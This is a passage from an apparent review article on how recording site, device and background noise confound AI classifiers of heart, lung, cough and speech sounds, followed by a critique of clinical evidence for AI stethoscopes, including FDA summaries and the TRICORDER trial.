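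Pretraining a network to match two altered versions of the same piece of a recording could make it tolerant of noise and filtering, which resemble some differences between devices. But both versions come from the same stethoscope, so any trace of the device that survives the alterations helps the network match them. Pretraining may therefore preserve information about the site.

Ballas and colleagues report that ordinary networks lost up to 32 per cent of their performance on unseen collections, while pretrained networks lost at most 10 per cent. But in many of these comparisons, the pretraining included unlabelled recordings from the test collection. A hospital could supply such recordings before installing a program, but then its site would not be completely unseen.

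The comparisons without this overlap are less consistent. For networks trained on labelled data from PASCAL, pretraining raised accuracy on PhysioNet 2016 from 52.0 to 61.6 per cent, and on CirCor from 51.3 to 53.2 per cent. For networks trained on labelled data from PhysioNet 2016, it raised accuracy on CirCor from 49.9 to 57.7 per cent but lowered it on PASCAL from 55.0 to 31.3 per cent. The scores in that last case exactly match those of a model that gives every recording the same label. Even the highest of these accuracies, 61.6 per cent, is well below what a model would get on PhysioNet 2016 by labelling every recording "normal".

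Pretraining on a much larger collection of everyday sounds didn't solve the problem for Koike and colleagues' network either.

Pretraining more clearly reduces the need for labels. *Scattering Transformer* (2025) describes earlier work in which a speech network, trained further on unlabelled CirCor recordings, stayed accurate with only 13 per cent of the labels. Those recordings were all made with one model of stethoscope, so the result doesn't show how the network would perform on new equipment.

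### Training without sharing recordings

Federated training lets hospitals build a model together without sharing patients' recordings. Each hospital trains a copy on its own data and sends only the updated weights to a central server, which averages them and returns the result for another round.

In *A Federated Learning Paradigm for Heart Sound Classification*, Qiu, Qian and colleagues treated PhysioNet sites c to f as four hospitals, used site a to check progress, and tested the result on the unseen site b. The table shows how their best network's accuracy depended on where the training data were.

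| Training on sites c to f | Accuracy at site b |
|---|---|
| All recordings in one place | 76.2% |
| Federated, recordings mixed evenly among four clients | 72.1% |
| Federated, each site as its own client | 62.0% |
| The same, with some recordings shared by all | 65.4% |

Keeping the sites separate made the model about 10 points less accurate than mixing the same recordings evenly. Sharing some recordings recovered about a third of that loss, with a balanced score of 0.625. All four versions were less accurate than always answering "normal", which would be right 79 per cent of the time at site b.

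There is little reason to expect federated training to remove a shortcut. If each hospital takes one training step on all its recordings before each round of averaging, and the average is weighted by each hospital's number of recordings, the resulting model is identical to one trained on the pooled recordings, including any shortcut. Real systems take more steps between rounds, which changes the result but doesn't penalise the model for using site.

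ECG research faces the same differences between hospitals. *Label-Aware Federated Learning Improves ECG Classification in Heterogeneous Hospital Settings* (Dege and Hoog Antink) describes varying patients, recording conditions and diagnoses as a challenge for standard methods, and proposes a training procedure that accounts for the differences in diagnoses.

### Do more training sites help?

Adding a hospital gives a model more examples and more variety, but it can also create a link between site and diagnosis. Suppose hospital A has 100 ill people and 900 healthy ones. A model trained only there can't gain anything by recognising the hospital. If hospital B is added, with 500 of each, a rule that ranks everyone from B above everyone from A has an AUC of 0.74 on the combined data, without using any information about individual patients. If B had the same share of ill people as A, the rule's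 AUC would be 0.5.

*When More is Less* (2023) measured how often this kind of harm occurs in chest X-rays, using four public datasets and nine diagnoses. In 43 per cent of the settings, a model trained on data from two hospitals did worse than one trained on data from a single hospital, even though adding the second hospital made the training data more like the test data. The paper compared the models by their accuracy in the group where each did worst, across both hospitals.

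Results for heart sounds are mixed as well. When Han and colleagues trained on three collections instead of one, the balanced score on an unseen collection improved noticeably in only one of four cases. Adding devices did help in the Zambian cough study, where the added devices did not predict the diagnosis.

Before adding a source, a team can calculate the site-only AUC with and without it. If adding the source raises the AUC sharply, the team can take equal numbers of ill and healthy people from each site, though this discards data. For the PhysioNet collection, this would also mean dropping site e, because none of its sensors recorded both groups. Only 578 of the 3,240 recordings would remain.

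### Recording ill and healthy people alike

Preventing a link between site and diagnosis is simpler during data collection. Each site should record both ill and healthy people, in the same rooms and with the same stethoscopes. The share of ill people should be about the same at every site, though it needn't be half. If a site has several stethoscopes, staff could record each person with all of them or with one chosen at random. Staff should follow the same procedure for everyone, ideally without knowing the diagnosis.

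Good records make it possible to check the result. Han and colleagues recommend noting the device, the auscultation location, each person's age, sex and medical history, and an identifier that lets researchers keep one person's recordings together. They also advise recording for more than 20 seconds in a quiet place and using the same definitions of disease across collections.

The CirCor campaigns came close to this design by screening people with a single model of stethoscope. But a network can't learn from one device how to handle others, and networks trained on CirCor still did much worse on PhysioNet recordings. If researchers recorded each person with several stethoscopes, the device would not predict the diagnosis, and they could leave one device out of training to test the network on an unfamiliar one.

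## Has the same failure been found in coughs, lung sounds and speech?

Researchers have found similar failures in coughs and speech, and conditions that could produce one in lung sounds. In the clearest cases, something other than the illness distinguished the patients' recordings from everyone else's. This difference often wasn't the hospital, so leave-one-site-out validation would have missed it.

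### Coughs and COVID-19

In *COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis Using Only Cough Recordings*, Laguarta, Hueto and Subirana (2020) trained a network on coughs that 5,320 people had submitted through a website in April and May 2020. According to *A forced cough sound based pulmonary function assessment method*, the network had a sensitivity of 98.5 per cent and a specificity of 94.2 per cent on 1,064 test subjects. Many similar claims followed. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) counted 93 papers by July 2022, 44 of which reported an AUC or a similar score above 0.90.

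Coppock and colleagues then ran a much larger study as part of the UK government's pandemic response. Between March 2021 and March 2022, they collected recordings from 67,842 adults who had just had a laboratory test for the virus, 23,514 of whom tested positive. The volunteers used their own phones and computers to record some coughs, three sharp breaths out and the sentence "I love nothing more than an afternoon cream tea". The best network did better with the sentence than with the coughs, so the results below are for speech.

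When the team split the volunteers at random, the network had an AUC of 0.846. They also built a test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, matched on age, gender, recruitment channel and symptoms such as a cough or a sore throat. On this set, the AUC was 0.619 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.594 to 0.644). Training the network on matched people too raised the AUC only to 0.635.

Recruitment explains most of the difference. Some volunteers came through NHS Test and Trace, the national testing service, whose users had nearly all taken a test because they felt ill. Others came from REACT, a survey that invited people at random from the NHS patient register, whether or not they had symptoms. REACT supplied a higher proportion of uninfected people. Pooling the two groups therefore made symptoms a better predictor of infection than they are in the general population, much as pooling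 recordings from different hospitals can make the choice of stethoscope predict heart disease.

It is possible to estimate how well a rule would do if it knew only whether each person had any symptoms. If r is the correlation between symptoms and infection, p the share of people infected and s the share with symptoms, then:

AUC = 0.5 + r√(s(1 − s)) / (2√(p(1 − p)))

Coppock and colleagues report an r of 0.66 for this kind of recruitment, and p was 0.35. If between a third and two thirds of the volunteers had symptoms, the AUC would be 0.83 to 0.85. The team also built a test set to resemble the general population, with symptoms in 65 per cent of infected people and 20 per cent of the others. The rule's AUC on that set is (0.65 + 0.80) / 2, or 0.725.

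| Test set | AUC from "any symptoms?" (calculated) | AUC of the audio network |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers as recruited | 0.83 to 0.85 | 0.846 |
| Resembling the general population | 0.725 | 0.733 |
| Matched | 0.50 | 0.619 |

In the first two rows, the network did about as well as a single yes-or-no question. The network may have detected symptoms, which people can report without a recording. A classifier that used a fuller list of symptoms and details such as age and gender had an AUC of 0.757 in the general-population test. Adding the audio raised this to 0.787, a statistically significant but small gain.

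The AUC of 0.619 in the matched test could reflect a real effect of the virus on the voice, or something the team hadn't measured, such as the room or an unreported symptom. To investigate, the team replaced each infected person's sound features with those of the most similar uninfected person. A simpler classifier's AUC on the matched test then fell from 0.60 to 0.55, still slightly above chance. Because all the features now came from uninfected people, the team attributes the remaining above-chance performance to unmeasured confounders, but doesn't regard this as conclusive.

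Leaving out one region of England at a time would probably have missed the problem, because infected and uninfected volunteers had nearly the same geographical spread and recruitment worked the same way across the country.

Country matters more in tuberculosis research, where Zhang and colleagues found that a network gave higher predictions for countries with higher rates of the disease. They also cite an outside test of models from the competition that used those recordings. The models' AUCs were 0.689 to 0.743 on the competition's data but 0.480 to 0.615 on patients in Peru, although the recording procedure was very similar. The researchers who ran that test mainly blamed differences between the populations, while Zhang and colleagues think the recording conditions also contributed. Zhang and colleagues tried several established training methods meant to help models on unfamiliar data,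 but none gave a consistent improvement.

### Lung sounds and one dominant microphone

The main public benchmark for lung sounds is the ICBHI 2017 database, which has 920 recordings of 126 people. Teams from the University of Aveiro in Portugal and the Aristotle University of Thessaloniki in Greece made the recordings at sampling frequencies from 4,000 to 44,100 Hz, according to *Robust Deep Learning Frameworks for Acoustic Scene and Respiratory Sound Classification* (2021). The teams worked independently, and *Improving the Robustness and Clinical Applicability of Automatic Respiratory Sound Classification* notes that they recorded in both clinical and non-clinical settings. Experts labelled each of the 6,898 breaths as normal or as containing crackles, wheezes or both.

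The teams used three stethoscopes and a separate microphone, the AKG C417L. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Stethoscope-guided Supervised Contrastive Learning for Cross-domain Adaptation on Respiratory Sound Classification*, count the breaths from each device in the official training and test sets:

| Device | Training breaths | Test breaths |
|---|---|---|
| AKG C417L | 2,510 | 1,836 |
| Meditron | 997 | 459 |
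| Littmann Classic II SE | 594 | 0 |
| Littmann 3200 | 41 | 461 |

*Metadata-Conditioned Audio Transformers for Adaptive Respiratory Sound Classification* (Kontogiannis, Tzamalis and Nikoletseas, 2026) reports that the AKG microphone recorded 63 per cent of the breaths but more than 80 per cent of those labelled as crackles. Labelling all breaths from that microphone, and no others, as crackles would therefore give a balanced score of about 0.62. This is a weaker shortcut than the site letter in the PhysioNet collection, which gives 0.74. These counts link the microphone to a sound, not to a disease, so the confound could be stronger or weaker for a model that diagnoses diseases.

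For 122 of the 126 patients, the teams used only one device, so it is hard to separate the effect of the device from that of the person. Where on the body the sound was recorded is another possible cue. About 29 per cent of breaths recorded over the windpipe were abnormal, compared with 35 to 40 per cent of those from the back and sides of the chest. Some of that difference is real, since lung disease doesn't sound the same everywhere on the chest.

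Kim and colleagues found that an ordinary network's features for the test recordings clustered by device, and they tried to prevent this with adversarial training. An audio transformer's average of sensitivity and specificity barely changed, from 59.6 to 59.8 per cent. The average for three convolutional networks fell from between 54 and 58 per cent to about 51. After this training, they classified nearly every recording as normal, and their sensitivity was only 12 to 14 per cent. Another method, which compared recordings using their device labels, raised the transformer's average to 61.7 per cent, but this gain of about two points is not much larger than the variation between training runs.

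None of these scores shows how a model would perform on a new device, because every device in the test set also appears in the training set. The Littmann 3200 is close to a new device, with only 41 breaths in the training set and 461 in the test set, but Kim and colleagues report scores only for all devices together. A separate score for the Littmann 3200 would be easy to calculate and much more informative.

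Kontogiannis and colleagues took the opposite approach and gave their network the recording device, the auscultation location, the length of the breath, and the patient's age and body mass index. Its score on the four-label task rose from 60.2 to 64.1 per cent. The network may have learned to correct for each microphone. It may also have learned that breaths from the AKG microphone are more likely to contain crackles, which would help just as much on the official test set because the same pattern holds there. To tell which, researchers would need test data in which the microphone doesn't predict crackles.

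Using a single device removes that problem. Akbasli and Serin (2026), in *Patient-level validation of a foundation-model pipeline for pediatric lung sounds*, analysed recordings that one Shanghai hospital made with one electronic stethoscope. They split the 19,693 labelled sounds, from 736 children, by patient. Their system distinguished abnormal sounds from normal ones with an AUC of 0.95.

Akbasli and Serin looked for other shortcuts. Doctors had marked where each sound began and ended, and abnormal sounds tended to be shorter, so segment length alone predicted whether a sound was abnormal with an AUC of 0.78. The system did much better, and its AUC stayed at 0.90 or above among segments of similar length. It therefore seems to recognise the sounds themselves, although a clinic's recordings wouldn't come with the segments already marked.

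The same system could barely identify the disease, with an AUC of 0.58 for separating pneumonia, bronchial disease and a third group of healthy or other children. It was right for 44 per cent of the sounds, whereas always answering "pneumonia" would have been right for 62 per cent. Doctors also use fever, oxygen levels and often an X-ray to diagnose pneumonia, so the sounds alone may not contain enough information. Reports of accurate diagnosis from lung sounds deserve caution unless the researchers also split their data by patient.

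### Diagnosing speech disorders from silence

Speech recordings contain long pauses, so researchers can remove the speech and test a model on what is left. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024), Liu, Feng and colleagues did this with the Pitt corpus, the largest public collection for research on detecting the disease from speech. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language.

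In the Pitt recordings, people with and without Alzheimer's describe a picture to an interviewer. The team used the timings in the transcripts to separate the subject's speech from the silences, and joined each recording's silences together. They then trained a speech network, wav2vec 2.0, on each version. For comparison, they repeated the experiment on Mandarin recordings from a hospital in Shanghai. The table shows the accuracy:

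| What the network received | Pitt, original | Pitt, after noise reduction and volume adjustment | Mandarin, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole recording | 97.2% | 82.0% | 81.0% |
| Subject's speech | 90.3% | 77.4% | 73.5% |
| Silence | 98.9% | 63.1% | 57.3% |

With the original Pitt recordings, the network did better on silence than on speech. Its accuracy on cleaned silence was 63.1 per cent, but about 63 per cent of the Pitt subjects had Alzheimer's, so a model that always gave that diagnosis would do as well. Its 57.3 per cent accuracy on silence from the Mandarin recordings was no better than always answering "healthy".

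The team also trained a network on the subjects' speech and tested it on the interviewers'. It was right 83.1 per cent of the time about whether the interviewer was talking to someone with Alzheimer's. Interviewers may speak differently to people with dementia, but the figure for the Mandarin recordings was only 64.1 per cent. Liu and colleagues attribute the Pitt results to background noise and other recording conditions, but don't establish exactly how the conditions differed.

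The network's 82 per cent on whole recordings after cleaning is well above 63 per cent, so speech probably contains evidence of the disease, but some of the shortcut may have survived the cleaning. The team also tested ADReSSo, a version of the Pitt data that the organisers of a research competition had already cleaned. Silence in those recordings still gave 61.3 per cent, whereas guessing would have given about 50 per cent because the two groups were almost equal in size.

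The failure is even clearer in classifiers that detect *dysarthria*, speech that is hard to understand because illness has weakened or disrupted muscle control. Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022), in *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases*, tested seven methods on these two widely used collections, leaving out one speaker at a time. On TORGO, one network classified 71 per cent of speakers correctly from their speech and 100 per cent from the gaps between words. On UA-Speech, the same network scored 98.8 per cent from speech and 100 per cent from the gaps.

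Schu and colleagues estimated how loud the speech was relative to the background noise. The average was about 11 decibels lower for patients than for healthy speakers in UA-Speech, and 6 decibels lower in TORGO. Dysarthria can make people speak quietly, which may explain part of the difference. If staff turned up the recording level for quiet speakers, they would also have amplified the background noise, and the noise in the silences would then be indirectly related to the illness. A model that relied on that noise would still fail wherever staff set the level differently.

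Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise*, extended the silence test to five collections. They report a weighted F1 score, which falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms and is 1 for a perfect model. These are their results with features from wav2vec 2.0:

| Collection | What the model predicted | Whole recording | Silence | Silence after noise reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
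| TORGO | Dysarthria | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| UCLASS | Where the recording was made | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.66 |

The TORGO result agrees with that of Schu and colleagues, but a fifth of its 15 speakers is only three people, so the exact scores mean little. Jouaiti and Ma also equalised the loudness of the TORGO recordings, but this evidently didn't remove the cue, because classifiers using only the silence still scored 0.92 with another set of features.

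The depression result looks worse than it is, because only 24 per cent of the people in DAIC-WOZ had depression, so always answering "not depressed" would score about 0.66. The model did only slightly better than that on silence, and no better on speech.

The evidence for Parkinson's disease is mixed. In MDVR-KCL, silence was much less useful than the whole recording, as it should be. But the test covered only seven or eight people, and cleaned silence scored 0.87 with another set of features. NeuroVoz reportedly used the same equipment and conditions for everyone, yet before noise reduction, silence scored between 0.65 and 0.71 with all three sets of features. The recordings may still have differed in some way, or the program that removed the speech may have left in breaths and faint sounds.

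The UCLASS speech archive contains only people who stutter, so Jouaiti and Ma used it to predict whether a recording came from a clinic or from University College London. They predicted the location more accurately from silence than from speech. This is the closest parallel in speech research to identifying where a heart sound was recorded.

### What is different about heart sounds

Site is the best documented confound in heart-sound research partly because the PhysioNet files are sorted by site. The files contain much less information about the participants, so researchers can't match them on age and symptoms as Coppock and colleagues did. Other confounds may be just as strong but harder to measure.

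The Alzheimer's and dysarthria results resemble the problem within site e more than the differences between sites, because patients and healthy people belonged to the same collection but their recordings differed in background noise. Testing a model on silence can help show why it scored well within a collection, which leaving out the whole collection can't do.

The average UA-Speech speaker's recordings contain about 22 minutes of audio without speech, more than twice the amount with speech. The same test is much harder to run on heart recordings because they have only short gaps between heart sounds, and those gaps may contain murmurs.

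A lung recording can contain both normal and abnormal breaths from one patient, so researchers can check whether a model ranks the abnormal ones higher when the person, room and device are the same. Heart sounds mostly don't allow this comparison. PhysioNet labels, for example, apply to the whole person. The nearest equivalent is to record the same patients before and after their condition changes, as the heart-failure team did at admission and discharge.

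## What would show that a heart-sound classifier works in the clinic?

A heart-sound classifier works in the clinic if its results are useful for the intended patients and improve their care. Good performance at sites left out of training is only part of the evidence. A convincing study would recruit these patients, such as older people visiting a family doctor, and give all of them an independent reference test. For valve disease, this is usually echocardiography, an ultrasound scan of the heart. The researchers would fix the classifier's decision threshold before seeing any results, and compare patients' care with and without the classifier.

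### What a positive result means

The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct. It depends on how common the disease is, as well as on the program. The winning entry of 2016, as Clifford and colleagues report, had a sensitivity of 0.94 and a specificity of 0.78. In 1,000 people, that would give:

| | 20% of people ill | 2% of people ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 188 of 200 | 19 of 20 |
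| Healthy people flagged | 176 of 800 | 216 of 980 |
| Positive results that are correct | 52% | 8% |

The classifier is equally accurate in both columns and uses no site shortcut in either. The first column resembles a benchmark in which a fifth of recordings are abnormal, while the second may resemble a screening programme.

The competition entry with a sensitivity of 0.73 and a specificity of 0.95 had a slightly lower balanced score than the winner. In a group of 1,000 people, 20 of them ill, it would flag about 15 of the ill people and 49 of the healthy ones, so 23 per cent of its positive results would be correct. A clinic with few scanning appointments might reasonably prefer it to the winner. Clifford and colleagues suggest that high sensitivity is perhaps best for referrals, provided the health service can handle the false alarms.

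The negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are correct, can also look impressive when few people are ill. The review *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection* cites a value of 98 per cent for an AI stethoscope used to detect weakly pumping hearts in 2,960 adults from four US health networks. If 2 per cent of people are ill, a program that labels everyone healthy also reaches 98 per cent. The study's AUC of 0.85 is better evidence that the device detected something.

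Predicted probabilities have to change with the disease rate too. A model is well calibrated if about 70 per cent of the people to whom it gives a 70 per cent probability are ill. McDonald and colleagues report an average gap of 8 percentage points between their network's predictions and the scan results, which is fairly good. But 45 per cent of the people in their study had significant valve disease. If a model is well calibrated in such a group, its 70 per cent should become 13 per cent where only 5 per cent of people are ill:

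new odds = (0.70 / 0.30) × (0.05 / 0.95) / (0.45 / 0.55) = 0.15

new probability = 0.15 / 1.15 = 0.13

This correction requires no retraining, but it assumes that the ill and healthy people in the new group sound like those in the old one, which is often false.

### Easy patients and hard ones

Telling known patients from healthy volunteers is easier than detecting heart disease in people who come to a doctor with symptoms. Patients already under a specialist tend to have advanced disease, and healthy volunteers tend to have nothing wrong with them. A family doctor sees people with mild valve disease, and others who are breathless because of lung problems. Testing on an unrepresentative range of patients causes an error called spectrum bias.

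A classifier's sensitivity can change a lot with the severity of the cases it is tested on. In cross-validation, McDonald and colleagues' network flagged 90 per cent of people with a severely leaking mitral valve but only 50 per cent of those with a moderate leak. Its sensitivity for the two groups together would be 70 per cent at a hospital where half the cases were severe, but 54 per cent if one in ten were severe, as might happen in screening. The team deliberately recruited many patients from hospitals to get enough cases, and expects lower sensitivity in a real screening population.

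The results also depend on which healthy people are tested. Eko Health, a US company that makes digital stethoscopes, found that its murmur detector EFAST had a specificity of 93.9 per cent in adults and 76.0 per cent in children. In regulatory documents republished by the consultancy Innolitics, the company says the program probably classified some children's innocent murmurs as signs of disease. A test that left out people with innocent murmurs would have missed this weakness.

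Leave-one-site-out validation doesn't correct spectrum bias. If every hospital records only severely ill patients and healthy volunteers, the recordings from the site left out will be just as easy to classify.

### What cleared products have shown

EFAST is on the US market through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Eko compared EFAST mainly with its own EMAS, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in 2022. It had compared EMAS with, among others, an Eko program from 2020. A company can therefore bring several generations of software to market without running a trial to see whether patients benefit.

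An FDA summary (2025) describes a test of EFAST on 2,460 recordings of 615 people from two sites in the United States and one in Canada. Cardiologists listened without seeing the scan results, and the company then combined their judgements with the scans to decide which recordings contained a murmur caused by structural heart disease. It left out 259 recordings on which the cardiologists couldn't agree, and these were probably among the hardest. On the rest, EFAST had a sensitivity of 83.4 per cent and a specificity of 86.0 per cent. The older EMAS scored 85.8 and 84.5 per cent on the same test data, so the newer software was no clear improvement.

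The summary gives results by age, sex and race, but not by site or stethoscope model. It also leaves out the numbers of ill and healthy people at each site, so outsiders can't calculate how well site alone would predict disease. They can partly check for an age shortcut, because the summary lists predictive values both for the test data and for a population in which 25 per cent have structural heart disease. These values imply that about 48 per cent of the children and 52 per cent of the adults in the test data had the disease, so knowing only whether someone was a child would have helped very little in predicting it.

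Eko's earlier tests have similar gaps. Innolitics' *Eko Analysis Software* lists a murmur sensitivity of 87.6 per cent and a specificity of 87.8 per cent for the 2020 program, both on Eko's own recordings. Eko also used the PhysioNet 2016 collection, but the summary reports a result from it only for a timing measurement, not for murmurs.

EMAS had a much lower sensitivity in an outside test than in the company's own test. For *External evaluation of a commercial artificial intelligence-augmented digital auscultation platform*, Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues (2025) recorded 1,029 people at one academic medical centre immediately before their heart scans. EMAS had a sensitivity of 39.3 per cent for valve disease and a specificity of 82.3 per cent. The figures in the company's test were 85.6 and 84.4 per cent, according to Innolitics' *Eko Murmur Analysis Software (EMAS)*.

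The difference in results is probably due largely to how each test defined a case. In the company's test, cardiologists' judgements of the sound helped determine which recordings counted as abnormal. The outside test counted valve disease seen on the scan, even if it made no audible murmur. An unfamiliar make of stethoscope can't explain the difference, because both tests used the same two Eko models.

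The counting method may also have lowered the figure. The narrow confidence interval, from 37.2 to 41.3 per cent, suggests that Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues treated each recording as a separate test. If so, a murmur audible at only one of the four auscultation locations could count as one success and three failures. Sensitivity was higher for moderate-to-severe or severe disease, at 88.9 per cent for a narrowed aortic valve and 63.3 per cent for a leaking mitral valve. But 21 per cent of the recordings were too poor to analyse, and in a clinic staff would have to record again or go without an answer. The journal later published an exchange about a correction to the paper, which is another reason to be cautious about the exact figures.

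### A test in primary care

*Artificial-intelligence-enabled digital stethoscope improves point-of-care screening* (2026) is the study closest to the intended use. It recruited 357 people aged 50 or over with risk factors for heart disease. They came from three US practices in the same area, according to the European Society of Cardiology (2026). Primary-care providers examined each patient with an ordinary stethoscope, and study coordinators made recordings for the AI. The AI had a sensitivity of 92.3 per cent, compared with 46.2 per cent for the providers, but its specificity was lower, at 86.9 per cent compared with their 95.6 per cent.

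These sensitivities come from only 13 patients, of whom the AI found 12 and the providers 6. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about 67 to 99 per cent for the AI and from 23 to 71 per cent for the providers. If the other 344 people all counted as healthy, the AI raised about 45 false alarms and the providers about 15. Finding six more cases may well justify about thirty more false alarms, but only about a fifth of the AI's positive results were correct.

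The disease rate here is 3.6 per cent, far below the 25 per cent that the FDA summary assumes when it adjusts EFAST's predictive values. In EFAST's test data, 90.5 per cent of "high likelihood" results were correct. The summary lowers this to 76.0 per cent for a disease rate of 25 per cent, and the same calculation at 3.6 per cent gives about 26 per cent.

Eko Health funded the primary-care study, according to The Hospitalist. In *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, Hinze quotes the Australian heart specialist Dannii Dougherty, who points out that several authors were current or former employees of the stethoscope's maker. Dougherty also notes that trained coordinators operated the device, so the results may differ when busy doctors use it.

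The reference test again required more than a scan, because a murmur had to be audible. The table compares this study with the other evaluations:

| Evaluation | People | What counted as disease | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMAS, company test | 615 | Cardiologists' judgement of the sound plus scan | 85.6% | 84.4% |
| EFAST, company test | 615 | Cardiologists' judgement of the sound plus scan | 83.4% | 86.0% |
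| Primary-care study | 357 | Audible murmur plus scan | 92.3% | 86.9% |
| EMAS, outside test | 1,029 | Scan | 39.3% | 82.3% |
| McDonald and colleagues | 263 | Scan | 72% | 82% |

Sensitivity is above 80 per cent in the three tests whose reference diagnosis took the sound into account, and lower in the two that used the scan alone. The patients and programs also differ, so the choice of reference test may not explain the whole gap. The first three figures mainly measure how well a program recognises murmurs that a person can hear. A screening service also needs to know how much valve disease the program will miss.

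McDonald and colleagues trained their network on scan results, so it could learn signs other than murmurs. They compared it with 14 general practitioners, who had a combined sensitivity of 62 per cent and specificity of 64 per cent. The comparison favours the network somewhat, because the doctors heard recordings through headphones and couldn't examine anyone. The team chose the threshold after the study ended, and one fixed in advance might have done worse. They also spread patients from each newly recruited site across the training and test sets, so the result is for new patients at sites already represented in the training set.

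### Does using one make of stethoscope solve the problem?

Eko's programs accept recordings only from Eko stethoscopes. This limits the recording-site confound, because hospitals using the programs record with much more similar equipment than the PhysioNet sites did.

Even when hospitals use the same make of equipment, they differ in their rooms, staff and patients, so cues such as ward noise remain. Using one make also hides how much a program depends on it. For example, tests on CirCor alone would not have shown how much worse its networks did on PhysioNet recordings.

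Even if a manufacturer's program is never used with another company's microphone, it may be used with a new model from the same company. Eko tested EMAS with the DUO and CORE, and EFAST with the CORE and CORE 500. The CORE 500 was used for 47.3 per cent of the EFAST test recordings, so the company could report results for each device without collecting new data. Leaving one device's recordings out of training, then testing on them, would also show how well the program works with unfamiliar equipment.

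McDonald and colleagues used two stethoscopes, a Littmann 3200 and an Eko DUO, and say this gives them confidence that their network could work with existing devices. Training on recordings from one stethoscope and testing on recordings from the other would give stronger evidence.

### Does it change care?

The largest trial of an AI stethoscope found no increase in diagnoses. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 96 British general practices, with 701,933 patients, to receive AI stethoscopes and training. Another 109 practices, with 851,242 patients, continued with usual care.

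The device recorded 15 seconds of heart sound and a simple ECG. Three algorithms checked these recordings for signs of a weakly pumping heart, atrial fibrillation and valve disease. After 12 months, the rate of new heart-failure diagnoses in the AI group was 0.94 times that in the other group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). Hinze reports that diagnoses of atrial fibrillation and valve disease didn't increase significantly either. The valve-disease result is the most relevant to heart-sound classifiers, because an ECG can help detect the other two conditions.

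One explanation is that doctors seldom used the device. The TRICORDER protocol left its use to their discretion, and they made 12,725 examinations, fewer than two for every 100 registered patients. In *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Medcalf reports that use declined in some practices because the device added steps and didn't fit well with their record systems.

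The trial is better known for comparing patients whom doctors examined with the device to similar patients in the control practices. The examined patients were diagnosed with heart failure at 2.33 times the rate of the control patients, atrial fibrillation at 3.45 times and valve disease at 1.92 times. News reports in August 2025 presented these figures as evidence of success. In StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley explains why they are much weaker evidence than the main result. The trial randomised practices, but doctors chose which patients to examine, and the comparison includes only about half of those they examined. The device may have led to more diagnoses, or doctors may have used it on people they already suspected of having heart disease.

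A rough calculation supports Lumley's caution. Suppose the device really multiplied heart-failure diagnoses by 2.33 among the 1.8 per cent of patients examined, and that their risk was average. Diagnoses across the AI practices would then rise by 0.018 × 1.33, or 2.4 per cent, but the main result is compatible with a rise of at most about 2 per cent. Doctors probably examined people at higher risk than average, which would make the expected rise larger. The calculation ignores when in the year doctors examined the patients, and the 2.33 is uncertain (1.28 to 4.26), but some of the apparent benefit probably came from which patients doctors chose to examine.

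TRICORDER counted diagnoses in health records, so it gives a poor estimate of how many cases the device missed. HospiMedica's *AI Stethoscope Detects Three Heart Conditions In 15 Seconds* reports that doctors later ruled out two thirds of the suspected heart-failure cases the device flagged, which implies a positive predictive value of about a third.

*Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection* reports a more successful randomised trial in Nigeria. Among the 1,195 women analysed, an AI stethoscope doubled the detection of pregnancy-related cardiomyopathy, a weakness of the heart muscle, compared with routine obstetric care. The researchers planned a recording for everyone in the AI group, whereas TRICORDER let doctors decide whether to make one. The two trials looked for different conditions in very different patients, but together they suggest that how a clinic uses the device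 can matter as much as the algorithm.

### What guidelines and regulators ask for

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for reporting studies of medical prediction models. Researchers who follow it state how many centres took part and where. They also describe how they measured any differences in performance between hospitals, and report the results if they examined such differences. A team that did not compare performance between hospitals can therefore follow the checklist without publishing a per-site table.

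PROBAST+AI is a 2025 tool for judging whether a study's methods could have biased its results and whether those results apply to the patients the reader cares about. Its questions cover the participants and data, the information the model uses, the diagnosis and the analysis. Recruiting patients from hospitals and healthy people from elsewhere would raise concerns in these areas. So would letting the staff who make the recordings know the diagnosis, which was possible in McDonald and colleagues' study.

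The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint principles for machine learning in medical devices in 2021. Under one principle, training and test data should be independent, and developers should consider whether shared patients, recording methods or sites could link them. This comes close to recommending a test at unseen sites, but it does not require a particular study design or minimum score. EFAST's public summary does not specify whether the three test sites also supplied training recordings.

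### Five things to ask for

EFAST's public summary provides only the predictive values in the fourth item below. A reader assessing any heart-sound classifier should ask for:

1. The site-only baseline, calculated separately for each device or room if a site used more than one.
2. A table with the number of ill and healthy people at each site, the equipment used, and the sensitivity, specificity and AUC there.
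3. Leave-one-site-out results for every site, with confidence intervals that treat each patient, not each recording, as one observation. The threshold should come from the training sites.
4. Calibration in the intended patients, and predictive values at the disease rate expected among them.
5. A prospective test in those patients, with a threshold fixed in advance and a reference scan for everyone, including people the program calls healthy. A claim that the program improves care also needs a randomised comparison.
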